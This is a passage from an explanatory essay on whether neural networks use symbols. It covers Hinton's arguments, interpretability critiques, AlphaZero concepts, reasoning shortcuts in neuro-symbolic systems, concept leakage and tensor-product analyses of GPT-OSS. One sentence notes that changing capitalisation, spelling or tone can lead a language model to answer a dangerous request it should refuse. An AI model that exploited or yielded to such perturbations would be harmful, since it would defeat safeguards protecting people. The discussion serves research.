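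Hinton explained the reasoning five years later in an MIT Technology Review interview, *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (October 2020). He described an old debate about mental images. The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn thought that people who rotate an object in their mind are moving something like an array of pixels, while his opponents thought they were manipulating a symbolic description. Hinton said both sides wrongly assumed that the mind works with a kind of representation people already understand because they use it outside their heads. Pictures on a screen are made of pixels and sentences on a page are made of symbols, but a brain contains "big vectors of neural activity". He guessed that symbols exist only in the external world.

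He had put this more strongly in the slides for a talk called *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, where he wrote that "sentences are not even the shadows of thoughts." He described a thought as a big pattern of neural activity that is nothing like a symbolic expression. In his account, people refer to the pattern by a string of words that causes it, or that it causes, and they mistake those words for the thought itself.

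Vectors were appealing partly for biological reasons. In WNYC Studios' *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, Hinton recalls Karl Lashley's experiments, in which Lashley removed pieces of rats' brains and found that the rats still remembered how to do things. Brain cells die all the time without each death erasing a memory, so a memory probably isn't stored in a single cell. This is good evidence against one cell per symbol, but not against symbols in general, because a tensor product representation also spreads each symbol over many units.

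Hinton's main evidence from AI is machine translation. In his Turing Award lecture (transcript titled *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*), he called it the ideal task for symbolic AI, since symbols go in, symbols come out, and linguists already knew many of the rules. In 2014, groups at Google and in Montreal trained one neural network to turn a sentence into a single large vector (a "thought vector", in Hinton's term) and a second to turn that vector into a sentence in another language. With some development this worked very well, and Hinton called it the "final nail in the coffin" of symbolic AI.

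The result refutes the claim that translation needs hand-written symbols and rules, but it doesn't settle whether the vectors have symbolic structure. Hinton says in the same lecture that one of the major improvements was attention, which lets the network look back at particular words of the original sentence as it produces each new word. Griffiths and colleagues point out that attention resembles the way a symbolic program looks up items in memory, because information at one position can direct the network to another. This is awkward for Hinton, because the approach that beat symbolic translation improved by adding a mechanism like one that symbolic programs had always had.

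Marcus makes a different reply in Nautilus. A language model typically starts by giving each word its own vector, much as ASCII gives each letter its own binary number, and he thinks such a vector is still a symbol even if it is called an "embedding". This is true of the first layer but much less convincing for later ones, as an example from Hinton's lecture suggests. The word "may" begins as one vector, ambiguous between the month and the verb. If "13th" stands next to it, later layers change the vector until it means the month. Context can shift such a vector by any amount, whereas the ASCII code for A is the same in every document.

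Silver and Mitchell (2023) propose a compromise in which symbols are critical to intelligence as "characterizations of thought", not as its building blocks. People would need symbols to explain their thinking, even though the thinking itself isn't symbolic. A symbolic explanation of a network could likewise be useful, but it wouldn't be a copy of what is inside the network, so its accuracy would have to be established in some other way.

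Even a rough symbolic description of a network is more than a metaphor if it predicts what happens when somebody changes the network. McCoy and colleagues took a language model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and edited it so that "clever" moved from the subject to the object. The model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Physicists never managed anything similar with the aether, so temperature is a better comparison. It summarises the motion of countless molecules, and no single molecule has a temperature, but we can use it to predict that heating a sealed can of gas will raise the pressure. This argument for symbols is only as good as the predictions, though, and McCoy and colleagues made theirs on tasks that suit symbols unusually well.

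### Complex systems and small named parts

A more recent version of the argument starts from the size of modern networks. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott describe AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through weak connections and the whole has properties that a few components would not have. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up the contribution of each neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott think it is similarly mistaken to explain a network through its neurons and circuits.

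People can't explain many of their own decisions either. A driver who picks one parking space over the next may have no reason to give, because many small influences produced the choice. A network's decision could arise the same way. Suppose 1,000 weak cues in an image each add 0.01 to the network's score for "stop", making a total of 10. An engineer who names ten of them has explained 0.1, or 1 per cent of the score. If the score came from two strong cues instead, naming both would explain all of it.

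Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte, about a billion times less. They argue that if such a short explanation captured everything the model does, it would be hard to see why the model had to be so large. They quote Hinton making a similar point in 2018 about a network that detects pedestrians. If simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, he said, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

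This argument rules out a one-page account of everything a network does. But an explanation, like an encyclopedia, can be useful even if nobody can hold all of it in mind at once. An engineer who asks why a network-controlled car stopped on a particular day needs only the parts relevant to that stop, and there may be few of them.

The point about edge cases is stronger. A short description keeps the general pattern and drops the exceptions, and Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a model's complexity exists to handle exceptions. If a simple rule matches 99.9 per cent of the 10,000 decisions a car makes each day, it is wrong on ten of them, and these will mostly involve strange scenes, such as a person carrying a stop sign across the road. Risks often arise in such scenes, so an explanation can be very accurate on average and still fail where a safety engineer most needs it.

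Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. In 2021, researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT and found a clear pattern, but sentences from a different dataset showed a different pattern. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla that seemed to carry out one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders had also disappointed. Hendrycks and Hiscott include saliency maps too, which highlight the areas of an image that supposedly affected a decision. These maps sometimes barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. That is strong evidence against saliency maps, but it is less relevant here because they highlight pixels and don't name any parts of a network.

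Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down instead, with patterns of activity across many neurons. They prefer representation engineering, a method Hendrycks helped to develop. In a simple version, researchers record a model's activations as it processes honest statements and then dishonest ones, average each set, and subtract the dishonest average from the honest one. If the honest average is (3, 1) and the dishonest average is (1, 1), the difference is (2, 0). Adding a multiple of this vector to the model's activations should make it more honest, and subtracting it should make it less so. Hendrycks and Hiscott report using such methods to make models more honest, harder to attack, and able to unlearn dangerous knowledge.

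But "honesty" is a human word that the researchers chose before they looked inside the model. The vector (2, 0) might track honesty, or it might track a confident tone that the honest statements happened to share. Drew McDermott would have asked what meaning was left after renaming it G0034. Meteorologists also name the quantities they use, such as pressure and humidity. Top-down methods therefore change the size of what is named, from a neuron or circuit to a pattern across a layer. Researchers who use these methods don't have to search for small mechanisms, but they still need to establish what their labels mean.

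### Concepts without words

Someone can reject Hinton's view of symbols and still doubt that people have the right ones. A network trained on far more examples of a subject than any person has seen may have learned useful distinctions that nobody has named. Chess is a good place to look for them because DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player.

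In a 2025 *PNAS* study, Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues searched AlphaZero for such concepts. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with one that it rejected, and looked for a direction in its activations that scored the preferred line higher. Suppose the activations are (2, 1, 5) for the preferred line and (1, 3, 5) for the rejected one. The concept could be a high first number or a low second number. If the activations in another position are (4, 6, 2) for the preferred line and (3, 2, 2) for the rejected one, only the high first number still fits. The real method used far longer vectors and favoured directions that used few of the entries.

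Schut and colleagues then filtered the candidates twice. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to a weaker version of AlphaZero by training that version on positions that illustrated the concept and testing it on others. They also dropped concepts that activation patterns from human games could account for as well as those from AlphaZero's own games. The remaining concepts were useful and apparently uncommon in human play.

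In the final experiment, four top grandmasters each attempted puzzles built around a few of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles built around the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts in words. All four improved, by 6, 16, 25 and 42 percentage points, and the one who improved most had solved none of the first set.

Each round had only 12 to 16 puzzles, so a gain of 6 points is a single puzzle. The study also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice, so the players may partly have been getting used to its general style. Even so, it is striking that some of the best players in the world could learn anything from a few examples of an unnamed pattern. If the gains are real, they also count against the idea that networks work in a way people can never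 follow, because the grandmasters learned concepts they had lacked.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines have different concepts, and treat interpretability as a problem of communication between them. They propose coining new words, both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach to machines. A good new word would be general enough to use in many contexts and specific enough to convey precise information.

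Researchers added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the vector for that word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One such word let users control the length of the model's answers. Another made its answers more varied when users asked the same question repeatedly. These demonstrations show that a new word can work as a precise control, but both conveyed to the model concepts that English already has words for, length and variety. That is easier than teaching people a concept that only the model has, which neither demonstration did.

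The proposal also differs greatly from Hinton's position, because a new word for a machine concept is still a symbol, which people can combine with other words and put into rules. If engineers found that a car's network responded to some unnamed mixture of road width, shadow and the posture of people on the pavement, they could call it `blick` and write "slow down if `blick`". They would have to learn what `blick` meant from examples, as the grandmasters did, and check it as carefully as `red_light`, but a neuro-symbolic system could use it. A lack of words is therefore a reason to enlarge the vocabulary, and only the argument from graded computation challenges the use of symbols at all.

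### What the view predicts

If human symbols are the wrong vocabulary, descriptions that use them should leave a large part of a network unexplained, and that part should affect what the network does. To test this, researchers can write a symbolic description of a layer, calculate the activations it implies, and measure how far the real activations differ. They can then replace the real activations with the calculated ones, as McCoy and colleagues did, and check whether the network's behaviour changes. If a self-driving car drives as before, the unexplained part was unimportant, however large it was. If the car starts to fail to detect pedestrians in the rain, the unexplained part was helping to detect them, even if it was only 5 per cent of the activations.

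The versions of the view differ about where the remainder should be:

| Version | Expected remainder |
|---|---|
| Symbols are rough summaries of graded computation | Large for any set of symbols, including new ones |
| Networks are complex systems | Perhaps small on average, but large in unusual cases |
| People lack the right words | Large for human concepts, and smaller once unnamed concepts are added |

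Griffiths and colleagues give some evidence that a symbolic description of a network can leave out something important. Changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone can lead a language model to answer a dangerous request that it should refuse. A description of the request's meaning would treat all these versions as the same, so it would miss the change that made the model answer.

A large remainder is weaker evidence than a small one, because the researchers may just have missed better symbols. Defenders of symbols could say this after every failure. Their claim becomes testable when they commit to a vocabulary in advance and try it on inputs they didn't use to choose it, including unusual ones.

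## Does a built-in symbol mean what its name says?

Engineers who build a symbol such as `red_light` into a system usually train the system only on final answers, because labeling every concept in every image is expensive. Marconato and colleagues explain how this training can give the symbol the wrong meaning. A system takes a reasoning shortcut if it gives correct answers and obeys its rules while its concepts stand for the wrong things.

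Suppose a car has a network that outputs two concepts, `red_light` and `pedestrian_in_path`, and a rule to stop if either is present. The network has learned to output `red_light` for both red lights and pedestrians, and it never outputs `pedestrian_in_path`. The car still makes every decision correctly. An engineer then puts the same network into an ambulance with a new rule to keep going in an emergency unless a pedestrian is in the way.

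| Scene | `red_light` | `pedestrian_in_path` | Car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | Goes | Goes |
| Red light only | 1 | 0 | Stops | Goes |
| Pedestrian only | 1 | 0 | Stops | Goes (wrong) |
| Both | 1 | 0 | Stops | Goes (wrong) |

Marconato and colleagues point out that the shortcut does harm when people reuse the concepts or rely on them as explanations, but not when they want only correct decisions under the original rule.

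### Counting the meanings that fit

Marconato and colleagues describe such a system as two functions. The concept extractor is the network that turns an image into concept values. The inference layer, β, is the rule that turns those values into an answer. Write *g* for the true concepts in a scene and α(*g*) for the values that the extractor reports. The function α is a remapping of true concepts to predicted ones, and the system gets every training example right if

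β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*)

for every *g* in the training data. The intended remapping changes nothing, so α(*g*) = *g*. Any other remapping that satisfies the equation is a reasoning shortcut. This account assumes that each image shows clearly which concepts are present, and that each combination of concepts has one right answer.

Two yes-or-no concepts give four kinds of scene. A remapping can send each scene to any of four pairs of values, so there are 4^4 = 256 remappings. To fit every decision, a remapping must send the scene with neither a red light nor a pedestrian to itself, because no other pair makes the car go. It can send each of the three "stop" scenes to any of the three pairs that make the car stop. So 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 remappings fit every decision, and 26 of them are unintended. More images would not rule any of these out, since the four scenes already include every combination.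 The number grows quickly as concepts are added. If the network also reports whether it is raining, which has no effect on the decision, there are two "go" scenes and six "stop" scenes, so 2^2 × 6^6 = 186,624 remappings fit.

Changing how the network is connected to the rule doesn't remove these shortcuts. Neural predicates, the semantic loss, logic tensor networks and abductive learning all treat concept values the same way when the network is certain of them, so the same 26 remappings fit in every case.

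Restricting what the network looks at is more effective. Suppose it computes `red_light` from the traffic light alone and `pedestrian_in_path` from the people alone. In the "go" scene, both values must be 0. If the light turns red and nothing else changes, `pedestrian_in_path` stays at 0, so `red_light` has to become 1 or the car won't stop. The same argument applies when a pedestrian steps out and the light isn't red. Only the intended remapping is left. However, researchers first need a way to locate the traffic light and the people in the image. They can use either hand-drawn boxes, which are seldom available, or an object detector, whose mistakes affect the training.

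An engineer can check a task for shortcuts before training. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that turns the conditions on a remapping into a logical formula and counts the solutions. For the rule that three bits are all 1, it found six solutions, one for each order in which a network could report the bits. For the rule that the number of 1s is odd, it found 24, and 192 if the training data held only one example.

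Such counts are hard to compute for large tasks. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that even deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. It also shows that a quick check for whether the network could swap any two concept values and still give correct answers is not enough. A task that allows no such swap can still allow a longer cycle, in which the network reads 1 as 2, 2 as 3 and 3 as 1.

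### Four causes of shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues trace the number of shortcuts to the rule, the training data, the training objective and the range of remappings the network can learn.

The driving rule allows shortcuts because it gives three different scenes the same answer. If the label were 2 × `red_light` + `pedestrian_in_path` instead, each possible label (0, 1, 2 or 3) would come from only one pair of values, so no shortcut would fit.

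Too little training data can create shortcuts even under a strict rule. Suppose a network learns to read digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Two more examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, remove every shortcut. The first forces the network to read 5 correctly. It must then read 4 correctly to get 4 + 5 = 9, 3 correctly to get 5 + 3 = 8, and 2 correctly to get 3 + 2 = 5.

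In an example from Marra and colleagues, the training data contain no sums. The network receives three images of digits and is trained only on the rule that the first plus the second must equal the third. It can satisfy this rule by labelling every image 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes trivial solutions such as this from shortcuts in which the concepts take on some other meaning, as in the car example. The trivial kind is easier to notice because anyone who looks at a few outputs will see only zeros.

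The training objective matters because the usual one scores only the final answer. A network that labels both 2 and 5 as 4 is not penalized if its sums are correct, but it would be penalized if it also had to reconstruct the original images from its labels. The range of remappings the network can learn also matters, because a flexible network that processes two digits together can output them in the wrong order without changing their sum.

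A 2024 theorem concerns networks flexible enough to learn any remapping. If an answer in the training data fits more than one combination of concepts, some such network gives every answer correctly while its concepts are arbitrarily wrong, even with unlimited data. Another theorem applies when the count of shortcuts is zero. For neural predicates and most similar designs, any network that fits the labels perfectly must then have the intended concepts.

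A third result, from 2023, covers tasks in which one network reads each object separately. Its condition is that when all the objects have the same value, the rule gives a different answer for each possible value. Addition meets this condition, since two 3s make 6 and two 4s make 8. A rule for whether two bits differ does not, since the answer is "no" both for two 0s and for two 1s, and a network that swaps 0 and 1 still gets every answer right. If the condition holds, a low enough error on answers guarantees a low error on concepts. The guarantee is loose, though. With two objects, the bound on the concept error shrinks with the square root of the answer error, so making the bound ten times smaller takes a hundredfold reduction in wrong answers.

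*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) reports an experiment in which networks learned to add two digits, with every pair of digits in the training data. The researchers trained networks until they had 30 per method that fitted the sums almost perfectly. Among these, 97 per cent of the DeepProbLog networks had taken a shortcut, as had 83 per cent of those trained with the semantic loss and all of the logic tensor networks. None of the networks took a shortcut when they read each digit separately.

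### Right answers with wrong concepts

Shortcuts return when the training data leave out most combinations. In a standard test, the network sees only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and the digits in each pair are either both even or both odd. Networks can then swap the meanings of even and odd digits and still get every sum right, even if they process each digit separately.

Bortolotti and colleagues included this task in a benchmark called rsbench, along with a puzzle about patterns of coloured shapes and a set of computer-generated driving scenes. They scored five kinds of system on answers and on concepts, using F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a system reports things that aren't there or misses things that are.

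| System | Digits: answers | Digits: concepts | Shapes: answers | Shapes: concepts | Driving: answers | Driving: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Logic tensor network | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
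| Network using CLIP | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

DeepProbLog's result on digits is the clearest case of a built-in symbol not meaning what its name says. The system got nearly all the sums right while misreading nearly all the digits, and it used only about half of the ten digits. John Wentworth's warning that a variable's name is no evidence of what it tracks applies here.

The concept bottleneck models had an advantage because the researchers gave them labels for some of the concepts. Their concepts were the best on all three tasks but still poor, and their answers were bad when the rule was too complex for a single layer of weights to express. The concept scores of the last two systems are less reliable because neither system reports concepts. The researchers had to extract them after training, with a method that adds its own errors.

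Bortolotti and colleagues also tried the emergency rule on the driving scenes. DeepProbLog's answer score fell from 0.80 to 0.62, and the logic tensor network's fell from 0.82 to 0.72.

Experiments on real driving images gave similar results. The BDD-OIA dataset contains about 23,000 dashcam images with labels for four actions, such as stopping or turning left, and for 21 concepts. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, DeepProbLog scored 71 per cent on actions and 39 per cent on concepts when it learned from the actions alone. When it also learned from concept labels, it scored 68 per cent on actions and 61 per cent on concepts. So shortcuts probably explain about 20 points of the shortfall in the concept score. They can't explain all of it, because the network still often got concepts wrong when it had learned from their labels. Some of those labels were also wrong. In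 many images where the car could turn left, the annotators had marked the relevant concepts as absent.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts, but labels cost money, and a few may not be enough. A flexible network can fit the labels on the combinations of concepts it has seen and get the others wrong, and 21 yes-or-no concepts can form up to about two million combinations. Labelling only some of the concepts can also fail. When researchers labelled every 4 and every 9 in the training data for the even-and-odd task, DeepProbLog's concept score stayed close to zero.

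Another remedy is to train one network on several tasks that share the same concepts, so that a shortcut has to satisfy all the rules at once. When researchers trained DeepProbLog on a small set of digit pairs, its concept score was 0 per cent with addition alone, 38 per cent with multiplication alone, and 99.8 per cent with both. But every task needs its own labels, and it isn't always obvious which tasks will work. In the earlier example of 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 gets both the sums and the products, 20 and 6, right. Marconato and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that training on the products as well leaves only the intended reading. A third task, which asks whether the first digit is larger than the second, would rule out this swap.

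Reconstruction needs no extra labels. It adds a second network, called a decoder, that has to redraw the image from the concepts. This would expose a car that reports `red_light` for both pedestrians and red lights, because that concept wouldn't indicate which one to draw, but it would miss a car that consistently swaps the two names. The method also requires a larger system and suits simple images much better than street scenes, where the decoder would have to draw a pedestrian against a complicated background. On the even-and-odd task, it had almost no effect by itself.

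If someone notices that two concepts' names are swapped, they can easily fix the error by exchanging the names, but renaming cannot separate two concepts that the network has merged.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) uses prototypes to reduce the number of labels needed. The network turns each image into a vector, and the prototype for a concept is the average of the vectors for its few labelled examples. The closer an image is to a prototype, the more probable that concept is. If an image's squared distance is 1 from the prototype for "3" and 3 from the prototype for "8", and these are the only options, the probability of "3" is e^−1/(e^−1 + e^−3) = 0.88. Each correction during training therefore depends on what the image resembles as well as on the rule.

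With one labelled image per digit, this raised DeepProbLog's concept score on the even-and-odd task from 0.04 to 0.96. Labelling every 4 and 9 worked about as well for DeepProbLog, but only when combined with a penalty for overusing a few concepts. Prototypes raised the score on the shapes puzzle from 0.25 to 0.94, though it was only 0.42 when two of the concepts had no labelled example.

On BDD-OIA, 126 labelled images raised the score only from 0.08 to 0.16, and the results varied so much between runs that this gain is uncertain. The theory behind the method assumes that images of the same concept form separate clusters, which is reasonable for handwritten digits. Driving scenes may not separate this way, because a wet street at night may contain a pedestrian, a red light and several brake lights at once. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's results are strong evidence that a few labels can fix the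 problem in simple tasks, but not that they can fix it in driving.

If shortcuts remain, a system can at least report which of its concepts are doubtful. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) describes an ensemble, a group of networks that all learn to give correct answers but are penalized for agreeing about concepts. One network might label every pedestrian a red light, while another labels every red light a pedestrian. When a pedestrian appears, their average gives each concept a probability of 0.5, which warns the user not to rely on either. If the networks agree about green lights despite the penalty, that concept is probably sound.

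A single network often can't represent this kind of uncertainty, because many designs treat the concepts as independent. If such a network gives `red_light` and `pedestrian_in_path` a probability of 0.5 each, the chance that neither is present, and so that the car drives on, is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The ensemble avoids this because each of its networks predicts with certainty that the car should stop.

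In a digit experiment, the ensemble reduced DeepProbLog's calibration error for concepts from 0.69 to 0.37. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident a system is and how often it is right, so the ensemble was still far too confident. Training takes longer with each added network, though five to ten were enough in these experiments. People can also use the ensemble's uncertainty to choose which concepts to label.

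### Information that leaks through concept scores

Concept bottleneck models can also have this problem, even though people usually label their concepts. The concept scores are usually numbers between 0 and 1, and the part of the model that computes the answer can use small differences between them. Researchers call it concept leakage when the scores carry information about the answer that the true concepts don't contain.

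Suppose a driving model has just one concept, `red_light`, although the car must also stop for pedestrians:

| Scene | Share of scenes | True `red_light` | Score | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 50% | 0 | 0.1 | Go |
| Pedestrian only | 25% | 0 | 0.4 | Stop |
| Red light only | 25% | 1 | 0.9 | Stop |

Suppose a driving model scores `red_light` at 0.1 for an open road and 0.4 for a pedestrian, with no red light in either case. If an engineer counts a score above 0.5 as a "yes", the concept is right every time. The second part of the model has learned to stop whenever the score is above 0.3, so the decisions are right every time too. But the `red_light` score now also encodes whether there is a pedestrian. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which the score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball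 team, which helps the model predict "male".

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by subtracting the best accuracy anyone could reach from the true concepts alone from the model's accuracy. Someone who knew only whether there was a red light could be right in at most 75 per cent of scenes, by stopping for red lights and driving on otherwise. The model is right in every scene, so its leakage is 25 percentage points.

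*CBM-Bench* (2026) uses a measure based on information, which for each concept is

(information about the answer in the score − information in the true concept) ÷ total uncertainty about the answer

with negative values counted as zero. In the example, "stop" and "go" are equally common, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The score removes all of it, while the true value of `red_light` removes only 0.31 bits, so the leakage is 0.69.

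A low leakage value doesn't always mean that a model uses its concepts to predict the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage of 0.05 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.002 for an energy-based one. The highest value among the four designs was 0.11. The energy-based model's value is so low because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found in tests on artificial data that leakage depends heavily on how many input features and concepts a model has, so values from different tasks may not be comparable.

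Another test scrambles the concepts so that they no longer mean anything and checks whether the model still answers correctly. A model that depends on what its concepts mean should do no better than chance, which is 10 per cent on a task with ten classes. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, a model that takes its concept scores from CLIP failed the test by scoring far above chance, because its final layer could predict the class from the exact scores.

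Leakage makes explanations misleading and can make accurate corrections harmful. When the example car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation contains only one concept, "red light", with a score of 0.4, even though there is no red light. A safety driver who notices this might correct the score to 0. The correction is accurate, but that score held the model's only information about the pedestrian, so the car no longer stops. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* gives the same reason why correcting a leaky model's concepts can lower its accuracy.

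The simplest way to stop the leak is to use hard concepts, which means rounding every score to yes or no before the model computes its answer. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an improvised limit on how much information can pass through. In the example, rounding 0.4 to 0 removes the leak, but the car can no longer stop for pedestrians and its accuracy drops to 75 per cent. Some designers do the opposite and give each concept a vector instead of one number. This can make answers more accurate, but a vector has more room for extra information. In the tests in *Measuring What Matters*, one such design leaked nearly twice as much as the standard model.

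Rounding doesn't make leakage impossible. A model trained with rounding in place can learn to output "yes" for `red_light` when there is a pedestrian, which is again a reasoning shortcut. But `red_light` would then be wrong in a quarter of scenes, which anyone with labelled images could detect, whereas the leaky score passed every accuracy check. In a model with many concepts, the leak could be harder to notice, for example if the model reported rain whenever there was a pedestrian, but labelled images would reveal that too.

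Whether to remove a leak also depends on why it is there. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that some models have a deliberate side channel for information that the named concepts lack, and that forcing such a model to use only its concepts can make it much less accurate. The example car leaks because its designer left pedestrians off the list of concepts. Rounding the scores would make the car's explanations accurate, but it would also remove the information about pedestrians and make the car dangerous, so the designer should first add `pedestrian_in_path` and label it.

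## Do ordinary networks form symbolic structure by themselves?

Training can give a built-in symbol the wrong meaning, and it may also create symbols in networks designed without them. The most detailed evidence comes from McCoy and colleagues, who argue that networks develop tensor product structure by themselves.

### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

McCoy and colleagues' method, DISCOVER, applies to a network that turns an input into a vector and then turns that vector into an output. The researchers choose a set of fillers (items) and roles (positions). They then adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, *W* and *b* until the tensor product formula *W*(Σ *f* ⊗ *r*) + *b* matches the network's vectors as closely as possible. To test the fit, they take new inputs, replace the network's vector with the formula's, and let the rest of the network produce the output. The approximation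 accuracy is the share of new inputs for which the whole output is still correct. The fitting doesn't use the network's output, so the formula isn't directly trained to produce correct answers.

Their simplest example is a network that reverses lists of letters, so that Q M Z C becomes C Z M Q. They tried five sets of roles:

| Roles | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
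| Right to left | 4th from end | 3rd from end | 2nd from end | Last |
| Two-way | 1st, and 4th from end | 2nd, and 3rd from end | 3rd, and 2nd from end | 4th, and last |
| Neighbours | Between the start and M | Between Q and Z | Between M and C | Between Z and the end |
| None | Present | Present | Present | Present |

For each of ten trained copies of the network, two-way roles gave an approximation accuracy of at least 99.98 per cent. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, and left-to-right roles did poorly. This fits the task, because the network must output the last letter first however long the list is, so knowing that a letter is last is more useful than knowing that it is 4th. The formula without roles also did poorly, because it gives Q M Z C and C Z M Q the same vector.

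The formula could easily have failed, because most functions that a network could learn would not satisfy it. With left-to-right roles, for example, the vector for Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, must equal the vector for V M Z.

McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four network designs, including the transformer, the basis of most language models. Each design learned to copy lists of letters, reverse them, and interleave them by taking letters alternately from the start and the end. With two-way roles, the average accuracy was 0.973 in the worst of the 12 settings and above 0.99 in the other 11. The formula without roles did poorly in all 12. Roles based on neighbours also did worse than two-way roles every time, although there are 729 of them and only 21 two-way roles. The good fits therefore aren't explained by having more numbers to adjust. When the researchers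 trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, which doesn't depend on the original order, the formula without roles worked fairly well. The networks therefore seem to encode order mainly when their task depends on it.

### Sentence vectors in language models

A language model computes a vector for each token at each layer, not a single vector for the whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues studied the vector for the full stop because language models process text from left to right, and the full stop is the first token at which the whole sentence is available. They trained a separate network, a decoder, to reconstruct the sentence from this vector alone. In seven language models, the decoders reconstructed all the simple sentences, such as "The spy helped the poet". They typically reconstructed more than 85 per cent of lists of three to five nouns and more than half of the complex sentences.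 A single wrong word counted as a failure.

The researchers then gave the decoders the formula's vectors. When the roles were subject, verb and object, the decoders still reconstructed every simple sentence. On lists, vectors built with two-way roles did about as well as the models' own vectors. On complex sentences, two-way roles did much better than roles based on grammar, even when the decoder had to output the sentence's grammatical structure. So the full stop's vector seems to hold something more like a numbered list of words than a grammatical tree.

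The decoders often reconstructed the complex sentences better from the formula's vectors than from a model's own. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, a language model from OpenAI, the decoder reconstructed 71 per cent of sentences from the model's own vectors and 96 per cent from the formula's. This is surprising because the decoder was trained only on the model's own vectors.

To see how this could happen, suppose that having "doctor" as the subject adds 1 on average to some entry of the vector, but the amount varies from 0.5 to 1.5 between sentences. The decoder has learned to output "doctor" when the entry is above 0.7, so it misses the word in a sentence where the entry is 0.6. The formula always adds exactly 1, so the decoder never misses the word when given the formula's vectors. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real vectors have a symbolic structure but realise it imprecisely,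 as limitivism predicts.

The formula has one advantage in this comparison because it starts from the words themselves, so it can restore information that the model's vector has partly lost. The variation that causes decoding errors might also be useful to the language model for something other than repeating the sentence. The result is good evidence for an approximate structure, but it doesn't show that everything else in the vector is noise.

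### Six tasks inside GPT-OSS

The decoders were new networks, so their success doesn't show that a language model uses the structure itself. To test this, McCoy and colleagues put the formula's vectors into GPT-OSS and had it produce the answers. They chose six tasks:

- calculating expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3
- drawing conclusions from two premises
- predicting the output of short Python programs
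- turning active sentences into passive ones
- turning past-tense sentences into the present tense
- turning statements into questions

They replaced the vectors for the whole problem in all 25 layers and kept the real vectors only for the instructions and worked examples that every problem shared.

The best roles described each token's vector as a record of that token and all earlier ones. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "poet" would include "spy" in the role "subject noun, stored at the object noun". GPT-OSS did almost as well on every task with vectors built from these roles as with its own. The largest loss was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Roles that let each vector hold only its own token did worse, which suggests that GPT-OSS combines several items in one vector.

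If the vectors are sums of filler and role pairs, researchers should be able to edit one pair and leave the rest alone:

(Q, M, Z) − (Z as 3rd) + (U as 3rd) = (Q, M, U)

McCoy and colleagues' reported 90 per cent success rate is an average over 31 kinds of edit like this one in GPT-OSS. For example, changing the 3 to an 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked about 98 per cent of the time. Moving a letter from one Python list to another worked 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers edited only the vector of the token concerned, swapping one word for another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new position worked much less often. Information about position therefore seems to be spread over the later tokens too.

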